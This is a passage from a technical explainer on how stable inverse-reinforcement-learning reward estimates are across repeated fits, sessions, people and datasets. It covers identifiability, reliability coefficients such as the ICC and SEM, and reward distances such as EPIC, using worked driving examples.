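# Stability of inferred rewards across demonstrators, sessions and datasets

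## What it means for an inferred reward to repeat

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person values from a record of what they do. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number, with higher numbers for what the person likes better. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list uses that range from predicting taxi routes to teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres. When the subject is a person, usually nobody knows the true reward, so researchers can't check the inferred one against it. They can still check whether a second measurement gives the same result.

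Suppose a researcher studies a driver on the same road on Monday and Thursday, fitting a reward with one weight for speed and one for comfort, meaning gentle acceleration, and gets 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for comfort from Monday's trips but 0.6 and 0.4 from Thursday's. *Driver Digital Twin for Online Prediction of Personalized Lane Change Behavior* (2022) draws a conclusion from a gap of similar size between two drivers. It reports a weight against large accelerations of 0.696 for one driver, from 19 trips, and 0.425 for the other, from 20 trips, and concludes that the first is probably cautious and the second more aggressive. That conclusion depends on each driver's weight staying roughly the same over another twenty trips. If one person's weight can move by 0.3 between Monday and Thursday, a gap of 0.27 between two people is weak evidence about their characters.

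Several things could explain the difference between the two days. The driver may have been late on Thursday and wanted something else. She may have wanted the same thing on both days and driven a little differently by chance. Thursday's traffic may have left her fewer openings to drive gently, or the fitting program may have stopped at a different answer. Two different sets of numbers can also describe the same preferences, so the two results may not conflict.

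In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) recorded one person in a simulator following another car through nine scenarios, thirty times each, and fitted separate reward weights to every three-second segment. They treated the spread of the weights as the "richness" of the person's driving and fitted a probability distribution to it. On held-out runs, the distribution gave speed errors 24% lower than a single set of weights did (1.43 against 1.88 metres per second). That is a good reason to use the distribution for prediction, but it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from the driver's preferences. Three seconds of driving is very little data, so the fitted weights would vary even if those preferences stayed the same.

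### The inference problem

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$ (the driver's speed and lane, the gaps around her) and the person takes an action $a$ (brake, hold, change lane). The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$, and the reward $R(s,a,s')$ scores the step. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less, and the sum of the discounted rewards is the return. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

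Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. IRL turns this round. As Arora and Doshi define it, the researcher has every part of the decision process except the reward, plus a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and must find the reward that best explains them. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

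and the driver's weights for speed and comfort are the $w$'s in such a sum.

Which reward best explains someone's behaviour depends on an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally, which is too strict for real drivers because a single clumsy lane change would rule out the driver's real reward. Many methods therefore allow for noise in behaviour.

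### A choice rule shared with economics

The most common noisy model is the softmax rule:

$$P(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}.$$

Better actions are more likely, and the scale parameter $\beta$ sets how much more likely. Suppose overtaking is worth 2 to the driver and holding back is worth 1. With $\beta = 0$ she overtakes half the time, with $\beta = 1$ about 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$ about 95% of the time.

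Economists arrived at the same formula from another direction. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Daniel McFadden's work of 1973 on single choices, such as one between a bus and a train. In that model each option has a utility $r(a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The second term is a shock that the person knows about and the observer does not, and the person always takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale $\sigma$, then the observer sees option $a$ with probability

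$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(r(a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(r(a')/\sigma)}.$$

This is the multinomial logit model. In a choice with only one step nothing comes afterwards, so $Q(s,a)$ is just the immediate reward $r(a)$, and with $\beta = 1/\sigma$ the two formulas are identical. (For longer sequences there are two versions of the rule. One computes $Q$ as if the person will act optimally from the next step on, and the other allows for noise in the later steps too. In a single step they coincide.)

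Economists use this same formula to estimate taste weights from discrete choice experiments, which are surveys where people repeatedly choose between options described by attributes such as price and travel time. How much those weights change when the same people answer again is therefore evidence about how closely inferred rewards can repeat.

Economists attribute the noise to information the observer lacks, not to mistakes by the person, whereas in IRL it usually represents error or a built-in preference for varied behaviour. Under either interpretation, a person whose reward never changes will still choose differently on different days, so two fits should differ somewhat.

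When the reward is a weighted sum, $\beta$ and the weights enter the formula only as a product, so choices alone cannot show whether a driver cares twice as much or is twice as consistent. Researchers commonly fix $\beta$ at 1. A day of erratic driving then makes all the inferred weights smaller but leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

### Different numbers, same preferences

Choices leave more than the scale of the reward undetermined. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. Arora and Doshi credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, with noticing this first. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data.

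Two operations account for most of the freedom. Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant greater than zero. Potential shaping picks any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms cancel along any route, because each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts it. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains. This amount is the same for every route from that state, so the best route does not change.

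For example, the driver is behind a lorry and can follow it, change lane or drop back. Her present state has potential 1, and the three options lead to states with potentials 0, 4 and 2, respectively. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, each option's total is its immediate reward plus half the value of the next state.

| Action | Reward now | Value of next state | Total | Shaped reward now | Shaped value of next state | Shaped total |
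|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change lane | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Drop back | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing lane is the best action for both drivers, by the same margin, so the softmax probabilities are also the same. The two columns of immediate rewards represent the same preferences, but their correlation is only 0.5. Someone who looked only at those columns would conclude that the first driver likes following best and the second likes changing lane best.

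Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by positive scaling and potential shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of these operations and a third, which moves reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. A fair comparison of two inferred rewards has to ignore such differences, so researchers have built distances between rewards that do.

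For the driver with two weights, scaling cannot turn 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.4, because it preserves their ratio. Shaping is also limited, since few potentials produce changes that a weighted sum of speed and comfort can express. But the reward is nearly unique only because the researcher assumed that the driver cares about nothing except speed and comfort. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example without such restrictions, in which the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is itself a reward that reproduces the behaviour perfectly, which amounts to claiming that people want to do whatever they do.

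### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who build tests distinguish a measurement's reliability, the degree to which repeating it gives the same result, from its validity, the degree to which it captures what it is meant to capture. An inferred reward is meant to capture what the person values. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, mention that the parameters psychologists estimate from laboratory tasks often correlate weakly with questionnaires and show limited stability across sessions. The weak correlations cast doubt on the parameters' validity, and the limited stability is a failure of reliability.

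Reliability and validity need separate evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) reports on 31 people who typed in two clinic sessions, weeks to months apart, and fits a weight on typing speed to each session independently. Agreement between the sessions bears on reliability. Among the participants with Parkinson's disease, the weight fell as clinicians' ratings of motor symptoms rose, with correlations of about −0.7 in both sessions. This bears on the weight's validity as a marker of disease, but it does not show whether the weight captures what the typist values, since stiff fingers slow down even someone who wants to type fast.

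Low reliability limits validity, because a weight that varies at random cannot be a good record of a lasting preference. Inferring validity from high reliability is much less safe, because two fits under the same wrong model can share the same error, and Skalse and Abate argue that the standard behavioural models do not match how people choose.

### Four kinds of repetition

"The result repeats" can mean at least four things, and they test different parts of the inference.

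| Repetition | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another training run | Person, recordings, features, choice model | Random starting point and other chance elements of training |
| Same person, another session | Person, task, method | Day, mood, circumstances, a new sample of noisy choices |
| Another person | Task, method | The person, and again the sample of choices |
| Another dataset | Features, method, sometimes the people | Surroundings, recording, which situations come up |

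Inferred rewards can differ between training runs even when the behaviour is the same. Kim and colleagues trained their program several times on the same recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The rewards from different runs correlated at about 0.80 in the crossing task and 0.87 on the highway. A correlation of 0.80 leaves 36% of the variance in one run's rewards unexplained by the other's, and differences in people's behaviour can't account for any of it. Simpler rewards can be more consistent. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) shows weights on safety, progress and comfort converging in 15 trials from random starting points. But repeated runs don't test the model's assumptions. When the same study used a cruder model of how the two drivers anticipate each other, the weights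 for both cars moved towards safety and comfort.

A driver and her circumstances can both change between sessions. But the rewards inferred from her Monday and Thursday trips may also differ because of variation between training runs, which would appear even if both runs used only Monday's trips. A researcher who wants to say that the driver changed should therefore refit Monday's data first to measure that variation. Any remaining difference still combines real change in what she wants with chance variation in her choices.

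Inferred rewards can differ between people without any fault in the method, because people value different things. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that most drivers' rewards favour keeping risk low in front and behind, while the weights on speed, ride comfort and effects on other drivers vary. Attributing that variation to personality requires knowing how much the weights inferred for a single driver vary. Some studies test a weaker claim, that one person's weights predict another person's behaviour. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), weights learned from ten reaching movements predicted a second person's movements with errors of the same order of magnitude as in training. This was the only other person tested, and good prediction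 does not show that fitting the second person's movements would have produced the same weights.

Another dataset changes the surroundings, sometimes only slightly. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a test of whether a person's driving weights depend on how other cars behave, comparing two sets of weights for each user. The two sets did not differ significantly for individual users; they pointed in similar directions and differed somewhat in size. Its explanation is that all the weights describe legal driving, which occupies a very small part of the space of possible rewards. If so, the two sets were likely to agree closely from the start, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the inferred reward repeats.

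Equivalent rewards can stop being equivalent when the environment changes substantially. Potential shaping does not change optimal policies under any transition probabilities if the reward may depend on the next state. But many models, including most in economics, let the reward depend only on state and action, so the shaping term has to be an average over the likely next states in one particular environment. That average is wrong in a new environment where the same action leads to different states. Rawat and Rust show that two such rewards can imply identical behaviour in the environment of the data and different behaviour in a new one, so two fits to a driver's trips in one city could agree on every trip there and still give conflicting predictions for another city. They also cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two environments with sufficiently different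 transitions identifies the reward up to a constant. A second dataset of that kind can therefore narrow down the reward as well as test it.

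## Reliability coefficients for inferred reward weights

Reliability coefficients measure how well two sets of estimates agree when a researcher fits the same reward weight to the same people twice. Psychologists have several such coefficients, which can give very different values on the same data because each counts different things as error.

### Stable values and error

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a model that writes each measurement as a sum. For the weight of person $i$ in session $j$ it is

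$$x_{ij} = \mu + t_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average weight in the population and $t_i$ is the lasting amount by which person $i$ differs from it. The error $e_{ij}$ is whatever moves this session's estimate away from the person's stable value $\mu + t_i$, such as noisy choices, a bad mood or a different training run. The model assumes that errors average out to zero and are independent of each other and of the stable values. The variance of the estimates is then the variance of the stable values, $\sigma_t^2$, plus the variance of the errors, $\sigma_e^2$, and reliability is the stable share:

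$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Nobody observes a stable value, but two sessions are enough to estimate this ratio. The two estimates for one person have only $t_i$ in common, so their covariance across people is $\sigma_t^2$. Dividing it by the total variance gives the correlation between the sessions, which therefore equals the reliability. (A mistake that recurs in every session, for example because the choice model is wrong, counts as part of the stable value.)

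### Correlation, consistency and absolute agreement

The table gives invented comfort weights for five drivers, rescaled so that each driver's speed and comfort weights sum to 1. The last column shows what Thursday's weights would have been on an icy road, where everyone drives more gently and every comfort weight rises by 0.2.

| | Monday | Thursday | Icy Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
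| Driver B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Driver C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Driver D | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Driver E | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pearson correlation with Monday | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ICC for consistency | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the two columns by the product of their standard deviations. Adding 0.2 to every value in one column changes neither the covariance nor the standard deviations, so the ice does not affect the correlation.

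The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people. To allow for ice, Liljequist and colleagues add a term $c_j$ that shifts everyone's estimate in session $j$ by the same amount. Its variance $\sigma_c^2$ counts as error in one version of the ICC and drops out of the other:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

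With two sessions the pieces are easy to find. The covariance of the columns gives $\sigma_t^2 = 0.020$, and half the variance of the drivers' changes gives $\sigma_e^2 = 0.005$. Consistency is therefore 0.020/0.025, or 0.80, with or without ice. For $\sigma_c^2$, take half the squared difference between the session means, which is 0.020 on the icy day, and subtract the 0.001 that noise alone would produce. Absolute agreement is then 0.020/0.044, or 0.45. (On the ordinary Thursday the means happen to be identical, so the same subtraction makes $\sigma_c^2$ slightly negative and pushes the coefficient up to 0.83. Nothing should be read into that.)

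Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both, since a consistency value well above the agreement value suggests a systematic shift. Consistency is enough for picking out the most cautious driver, but an engineer who wants to use Monday's weights in a car on Thursday needs absolute agreement. In practice the gap is often small. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues tested 39 people twice, two weeks apart (*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, 2024). For their behavioural measures, the Pearson correlation and the absolute-agreement ICC never differed by more than 0.03.

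Papers name and grade intraclass correlations (ICCs) inconsistently. Absolute agreement appears as ICC(A,1) or ICC(2,1), and consistency as ICC(C,1) or ICC(3,1). Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, describe ICC(3,1) as a measure of agreement, although it is the consistency form and ignores any shift between sessions that all demonstrators share. Karvelis and colleagues call an ICC excellent above 0.9, whereas Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, use the word from 0.8. Samples are usually too small for such grades to mean much. In one of Hedge and colleagues' studies, an ICC of 0.60 from 47 people had a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.78, which runs from poor to good on Karvelis and colleagues' scale.

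The 1 in these labels means the coefficient describes a single measurement, and a $k$ means it describes the average of $k$ measurements. The average is more reliable because averaging divides the error variance by $k$. For example, a single-run reliability of 0.5 becomes 0.75 for the average of three runs. Kim and colleagues used ICC(A,k) across three training runs to decide how long to train the part of their model that estimates how far ahead people plan. Among the training lengths that gave good enough predictions of behaviour, they chose the one with the highest reliability, so that reliability value is likely to be somewhat optimistic.

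### Error in the units of the weight

An ICC has no units, so it can't tell a researcher whether a change of 0.3 in one driver's weight is large. The standard error of measurement (SEM) can. It is the standard deviation of the error, $\sigma_e$, and it follows from the reliability: if the stable share of the variance is the ICC, the error share is 1 − ICC, so

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}},$$

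where SD is the standard deviation of the estimates across people. For the five drivers this is 0.158 × √0.2, or about 0.07. If errors follow a normal distribution, roughly 68% of estimates fall within one SEM of the person's stable value.

A change between two sessions contains two errors. Their variances add up to $2\sigma_e^2$, so the change in a person whose preferences stay put has a standard deviation of √2 × SEM, and 95% of such changes are smaller than

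$$\text{MDC}_{95} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM}.$$

The minimal detectable change here is 0.196. The driver's comfort weight fell by more than that, from 0.7 on Monday to 0.4 on Thursday. If her weights are about as noisy as those used to calculate the threshold, chance error alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the threshold cannot distinguish a change in what she wanted from a change in traffic. The same threshold applies to the difference between two people measured once each.

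Bland-Altman limits give the same information without an ICC. The researcher plots each person's change against the average of their two estimates, and draws lines at the mean change plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the changes. The limits are −0.196 and 0.196 for the ordinary Thursday and 0.004 and 0.396 for the icy one, so the shift is easy to see. Half the distance between the limits equals the minimal detectable change, as in the keystroke data in Bondade (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*. The plot can also show that people with large weights change more than people with small ones, in which case a single SEM is wrong for nearly everyone.

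The first formula's result depends on which type of ICC is used. *The Dutch Lower Extremity Functional Scale was highly reliable, valid and responsive*, a validation study of a leg-function questionnaire, uses the absolute-agreement ICC, which counts any uniform shift as error. Doing the same for the icy Thursday, with the shift's variance included in the SD, gives an SEM of 0.155 and a minimal detectable change of 0.43. Hedge and colleagues take the square root of the error variance alone, which leaves the minimal detectable change at 0.196 but requires the researcher to subtract the shift before judging any one driver.

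### Agreement between the predictions of two models

A researcher can also ignore the weights and compare the choices they predict. Suppose the model fitted to Monday's trips and the model fitted to Thursday's both predict the driver's most likely action in the same 100 situations, and agree in 84 of them. Each model predicts "stay in lane" 90 times and the same alternative 10 times. Two models that picked at random with those frequencies would agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the observed agreement is only slightly above what chance would produce.

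Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Here each model predicts a lane change in 10 situations, but only two of these situations are the same for both, so the models rarely agree on the decisions that reveal anything about the driver.

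Kappa depends heavily on which situations the researcher includes. A set with more chances to overtake could give a very different value for the same two models. Kappa also doesn't distinguish a near tie between two actions from a strong preference, so a tiny change in a weight can flip a prediction and count as a full disagreement.

### When people resemble each other

The ICC compares error with the differences between people, so it can be low either because the estimates are noisy or because the people are alike.

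Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, a person reports which way an arrow points while ignoring symbols above and below it. Response times on the easy trials had an SEM of 24 milliseconds and an ICC of 0.74 in the first study. The extra time people needed when the surrounding arrows pointed the other way had a smaller SEM of 15 milliseconds, but an ICC of only 0.40. This ICC was lower because students differed much less in how far the arrows slowed them down than in overall speed. Another task used large letters built out of small ones. People identified the large letter faster, and this effect was of similar size in both sessions, but its ICC was 0.

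Experimenters call an effect reliable if it shows up in nearly every participant, which is easiest when participants hardly differ, but a researcher who wants to rank people needs them to differ. The variance between people is in the numerator of the ICC and in the denominator of the t-test that experimenters use, so low variance can make an effect both easy to replicate and useless for telling people apart. Hedge and colleagues call this the reliability paradox.

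For inferred rewards, this means that, for a given SEM, the ICC falls as demonstrators agree more closely. Suppose drivers' stable comfort weights all lie close to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the SEM is 0.01. About 95% of the estimates are within 0.02 of the true value, seven times as precise as in the table above, but the ICC is 0.2 instead of 0.8. If all the drivers had exactly the same reward, the ICC would be 0 however accurate the estimates were. Such data suit a researcher who wants a single reward for a whole population, who should report the SEM. For a researcher who wants to describe individual drivers, they show that the drivers barely differ on this weight.

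The dependence also works the other way, since recruiting a more varied group raises the ICC without making any estimate better. An ICC from one sample therefore doesn't carry over to another, and it is hard to interpret unless the study also gives the spread between people and the SEM. (Hierarchical models estimate the two variances together with the weights.)

### The cap on correlations with other measures

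Low reliability also limits what a weight can be shown to predict. Suppose a researcher correlates comfort weights with some outside criterion, such as accident records. Random error in the weights doesn't change their covariance with the records, but it widens the spread of the weights, and the correlation shrinks. Error in the criterion does the same. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula puts the two together:

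$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}.$$

Even if a weight is perfectly related to a perfectly measured criterion, their observed correlation is only $\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x}$, where $x$ is the estimated weight. A weight with a reliability of 0.36 can therefore correlate at most 0.6 with any criterion, except by chance in a small sample. If the criterion has a reliability of 0.81, the maximum drops to 0.54. The limit is the square root of the reliability because that is the correlation between the estimates and people's own stable values, and no criterion can correlate more strongly with the estimates than those values do.

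One measure in Kim and colleagues' highway task was the change in how far ahead a person plans when another car is near. They report that its reproducibility across training runs was only 0.17 to 0.28. If those figures describe single runs, a correlation based on one run could not exceed 0.41 to 0.53. They averaged three runs, which raises the cap, and found a correlation of 0.29 with a questionnaire score for motor impulsivity. But the runs used the same recordings, so their agreement doesn't account for day-to-day change, and the cap for a lasting trait is lower.

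Researchers can invert the formula to estimate the true correlation. When Hedge and colleagues did this for two tests of the ability to hold back a response, the correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90. They present such figures only as illustrations, because the correction always raises the correlation and relies on estimated reliabilities. Measurement error also makes differences between groups look smaller, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out in response to several studies that had claimed otherwise. The error widens the spread within each group, so a difference of 0.5 standard deviations in stable values appears as 0.3 when the reliability is 0.36.

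### Weights without a fixed scale

The analysis so far assumed that the comfort weights were on a common scale. Raw weights from a softmax model are not, because they absorb the scale parameter $\beta$. Suppose the researcher skips the rescaling and all five drivers choose twice as consistently on the ordinary Thursday. Their weights for that day double, so the Pearson correlation with Monday stays at 0.80, but the consistency ICC falls to 0.64 and the absolute-agreement ICC to 0.22, even though no driver's preferences have changed.

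For raw weights, therefore, absolute agreement, the consistency ICC, the SEM, the minimal detectable change and Bland-Altman limits are not meaningful measures of preference, because the weights' units can differ between sessions. The Pearson correlation is meaningful only if everyone's scale changes by the same factor, and people differ in consistency. For example, five drivers might all care about speed and comfort in the ratio 3 to 7 but have lasting differences in how consistently they drive. Their raw comfort weights would have an ICC close to 1 and their rescaled weights an ICC close to 0. The ICC for raw weights would look like strong evidence of stable individual preferences, even though the drivers' preferences are identical.

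Bondade acknowledges that the keystroke weight mixes strength of preference with consistency of choice, but argues that its high retest reliability suggests the mixing does little harm. This doesn't follow, as the five drivers show, because a weight that mixes the two can be very reliable if consistency is itself a lasting trait.

Ratios of weights don't depend on the reward's scale, and neither does kappa, which uses only the most likely action. Correlating two rewards within one person, across states and actions, also removes the scale. Kim and colleagues report such correlations of 0.80 and 0.87 for repeated training runs. They measure how well the pattern of a person's reward repeats, and they would be just as high if every participant had the same reward. Potential shaping can still distort these correlations, as it did for the driver behind the lorry.

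## Distances between rewards that ignore scale and shaping

Because of potential shaping, subtracting one inferred reward from another says little about whether they agree.

Suppose a driver is always either behind a lorry or on the open road, and at each step she can stay or switch. The discount factor is 0.5. One researcher infers a reward of 2 for every step that ends on the open road, and another infers a reward of 1 for every step that begins there.

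| Step | Reward for arriving | Reward for being there | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry to lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lorry to open road | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Open road to lorry | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Open road to open road | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both tables describe a driver who wants to be on the open road, even though they differ in three rows out of four and their correlation is 0. Dividing the arrival reward by 4 and shaping it with a potential of −1 for the open road and 0 for the lorry gives the other table. The result of subtracting one table from the other also depends on the units, since doubling both tables would double every difference.

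In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that is zero between any two rewards that differ only in shaping and scale. It removes the shaping first, then the scale.

### Removing the shaping

Canonicalisation maps equivalent rewards to one standard representative before comparing them. EPIC's version deals with shaping and leaves the scale for later:

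$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar{R}(s') - \bar{R}(s) - \gamma\,\bar{R}.$$

Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the reward for a step from state $s$, averaged over actions and next states, and $\bar{R}$ is the average over starting states as well. The researcher chooses the state distribution $\mathcal{D}_S$ and the action distribution $\mathcal{D}_A$ used in these averages, and draws the start and end states of each step independently from $\mathcal{D}_S$.

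These averages are useful because shaping subtracts a state's potential from every step that leaves it. If someone raises the potential of the open road by 1, the mean reward for leaving the open road drops by 1 relative to the mean reward for leaving the lorry. The formula uses that drop to undo the change. Writing $m$ for the average potential over all states, shaping adds the following to each term:

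| Term | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $\gamma\,\bar{R}(s')$ | $\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-\bar{R}(s)$ | $-\gamma m + \Phi(s)$ |
| $-\gamma\,\bar{R}$ | $-\gamma^2 m + \gamma m$ |

The right-hand column sums to zero for every potential. The mean reward for leaving $s'$ cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$, the mean reward for leaving $s$ cancels $-\Phi(s)$, and the overall mean cancels the remaining $m$ terms. This works because the states at the start and end of a step have the same distribution and therefore the same average potential.

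For the two-state driver, let both states be equally likely. Under the arrival reward, the mean reward for leaving either state is 1, and so is the overall mean. The reward for the step from the lorry to the open road becomes 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Under the reward for being there, the mean is 0 for leaving the lorry, 1 for leaving the open road and 0.5 overall, so the reward for the same step becomes 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other rows are calculated the same way.

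| Step | Arriving, canonical | Being there, canonical |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry to lorry | −1 | −0.25 |
| Lorry to open road | 1 | 0.25 |
| Open road to lorry | −1 | −0.25 |
| Open road to open road | 1 | 0.25 |

One column is now four times the other.

### Removing the scale

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical columns, which ignores positive scaling, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

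$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The two columns correlate perfectly, so the distance between the driver's two rewards is 0. Opposite rewards are at distance 1, and uncorrelated rewards are at 0.71 rather than 0.5. The square root makes small disagreements look large. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.10, and 0.90 gives 0.22. The correlation of 0.80 that Kim and colleagues found between training runs gives 0.32.

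The square root makes the distance obey the triangle inequality. If Monday's reward is within 0.1 of Tuesday's and Tuesday's is within 0.1 of Wednesday's, then Monday's is within 0.2 of Wednesday's. Gleave and colleagues suggest using the distance to cluster rewards from different methods or data, reasoning that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. That holds only if the methods don't share mistakes.

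### The choice of coverage distribution

The coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$ sets how much each transition counts in the correlation, and this weighting can determine the result.

A third reward gives the driver 1 for staying where she is and 0 for switching. Its canonical values, in the order of the table above, are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. With equal weight on all four transitions, its correlation with the arrival reward is 0 and the distance between them is 0.71. If the coverage distribution contains only steps from the open road, the distance is 0, because both rewards are higher for staying there. If it contains only steps from behind the lorry, the distance is 1, because one reward is higher for leaving and the other is higher for staying. Data from a driver who seldom meets a lorry would therefore make two quite different rewards look nearly the same.

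Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, for example from a simulated agent that acts at random. A state with no weight in either $\mathcal{D}$ or $\mathcal{D}_S$ does not affect the distance, however wrong its reward is. Broad coverage also limits the damage from a single bad value, which spreads to other transitions through the averages. They derive how far the error spreads. In the two-state example, an error of 1 in one entry shifts the shaping correction by up to 0.625, but with a hundred equally likely states the shift is only about 0.01.

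EPIC's averages include, by design, transitions that can't happen in the environment at hand. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal route. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, even though observing behaviour could not distinguish them in the world without slipping.

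### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC against two other distances they had devised. They wrote the test rewards by hand, so they knew which pairs were equivalent. In their PointMass task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward is 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere, and an equivalent one adds a shaping term based on the distance from the origin. Both rewards have versions with and without a penalty for hard acceleration. The researchers used random actions to generate the coverage distribution.

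| Distance | Result for equivalent rewards |
|---|---|
| EPIC | under 0.001 |
| Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) | 0.58 |
| Episode return correlation (ERC) | 0.56 |

(The NPEC and ERC values are for one of the equivalent pairs.)

NPEC searches all the rewards equivalent to one reward for the one closest to the other, measuring closeness by subtraction. To remove the units, it divides the result by what the same search finds when it starts from a reward of zero everywhere. In theory, equivalent rewards are at distance 0. But the search has to cover every possible potential, which outside small tables means training a neural network to represent it. The training doesn't reach the best answer, so the 0.58 is search error. In more complex simulated tasks, NPEC often exceeded 1, its theoretical maximum. NPEC is also slower and less precise than a quick version of EPIC, which compared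 25 pairs in 17 seconds with confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. NPEC ran for over eight hours, and its intervals were up to 0.32 wide.

ERC adds up the reward over whole episodes and applies the Pearson distance to the totals. Shaping leaves behind minus the potential of the starting state, which is harmless if all episodes start in the same place. If they don't, it distorts the comparison. The following four long trips show this for the driver's two equivalent rewards:

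| Trip | Return for arriving | Return for being there |
|---|---|---|
| Starts behind the lorry and stays | 0 | 0 |
| Starts behind the lorry, moves out at once | 4 | 1 |
| Starts on the open road, drops back at once | 0 | 1 |
| Starts on the open road and stays | 4 | 2 |

From either starting point, the trip that ends on the open road has the higher return under both rewards. The rankings differ only between trips with different starting points, which the driver doesn't choose. The returns correlate at 0.71, so the ERC distance is 0.38 instead of 0. PointMass episodes start in random positions, and Gleave and colleagues show that shaping can then give ERC arbitrary values. ERC did reasonably well in two simulated locomotion tasks where all the rewards had similar shaping. In one of them, the EPIC distance between running and backflipping was about 0.71 regardless of direction, while the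 ERC distance was lower when both went the same way. But human recordings rarely all start in the same state, so ERC is risky for them.

### Transitions that never happen

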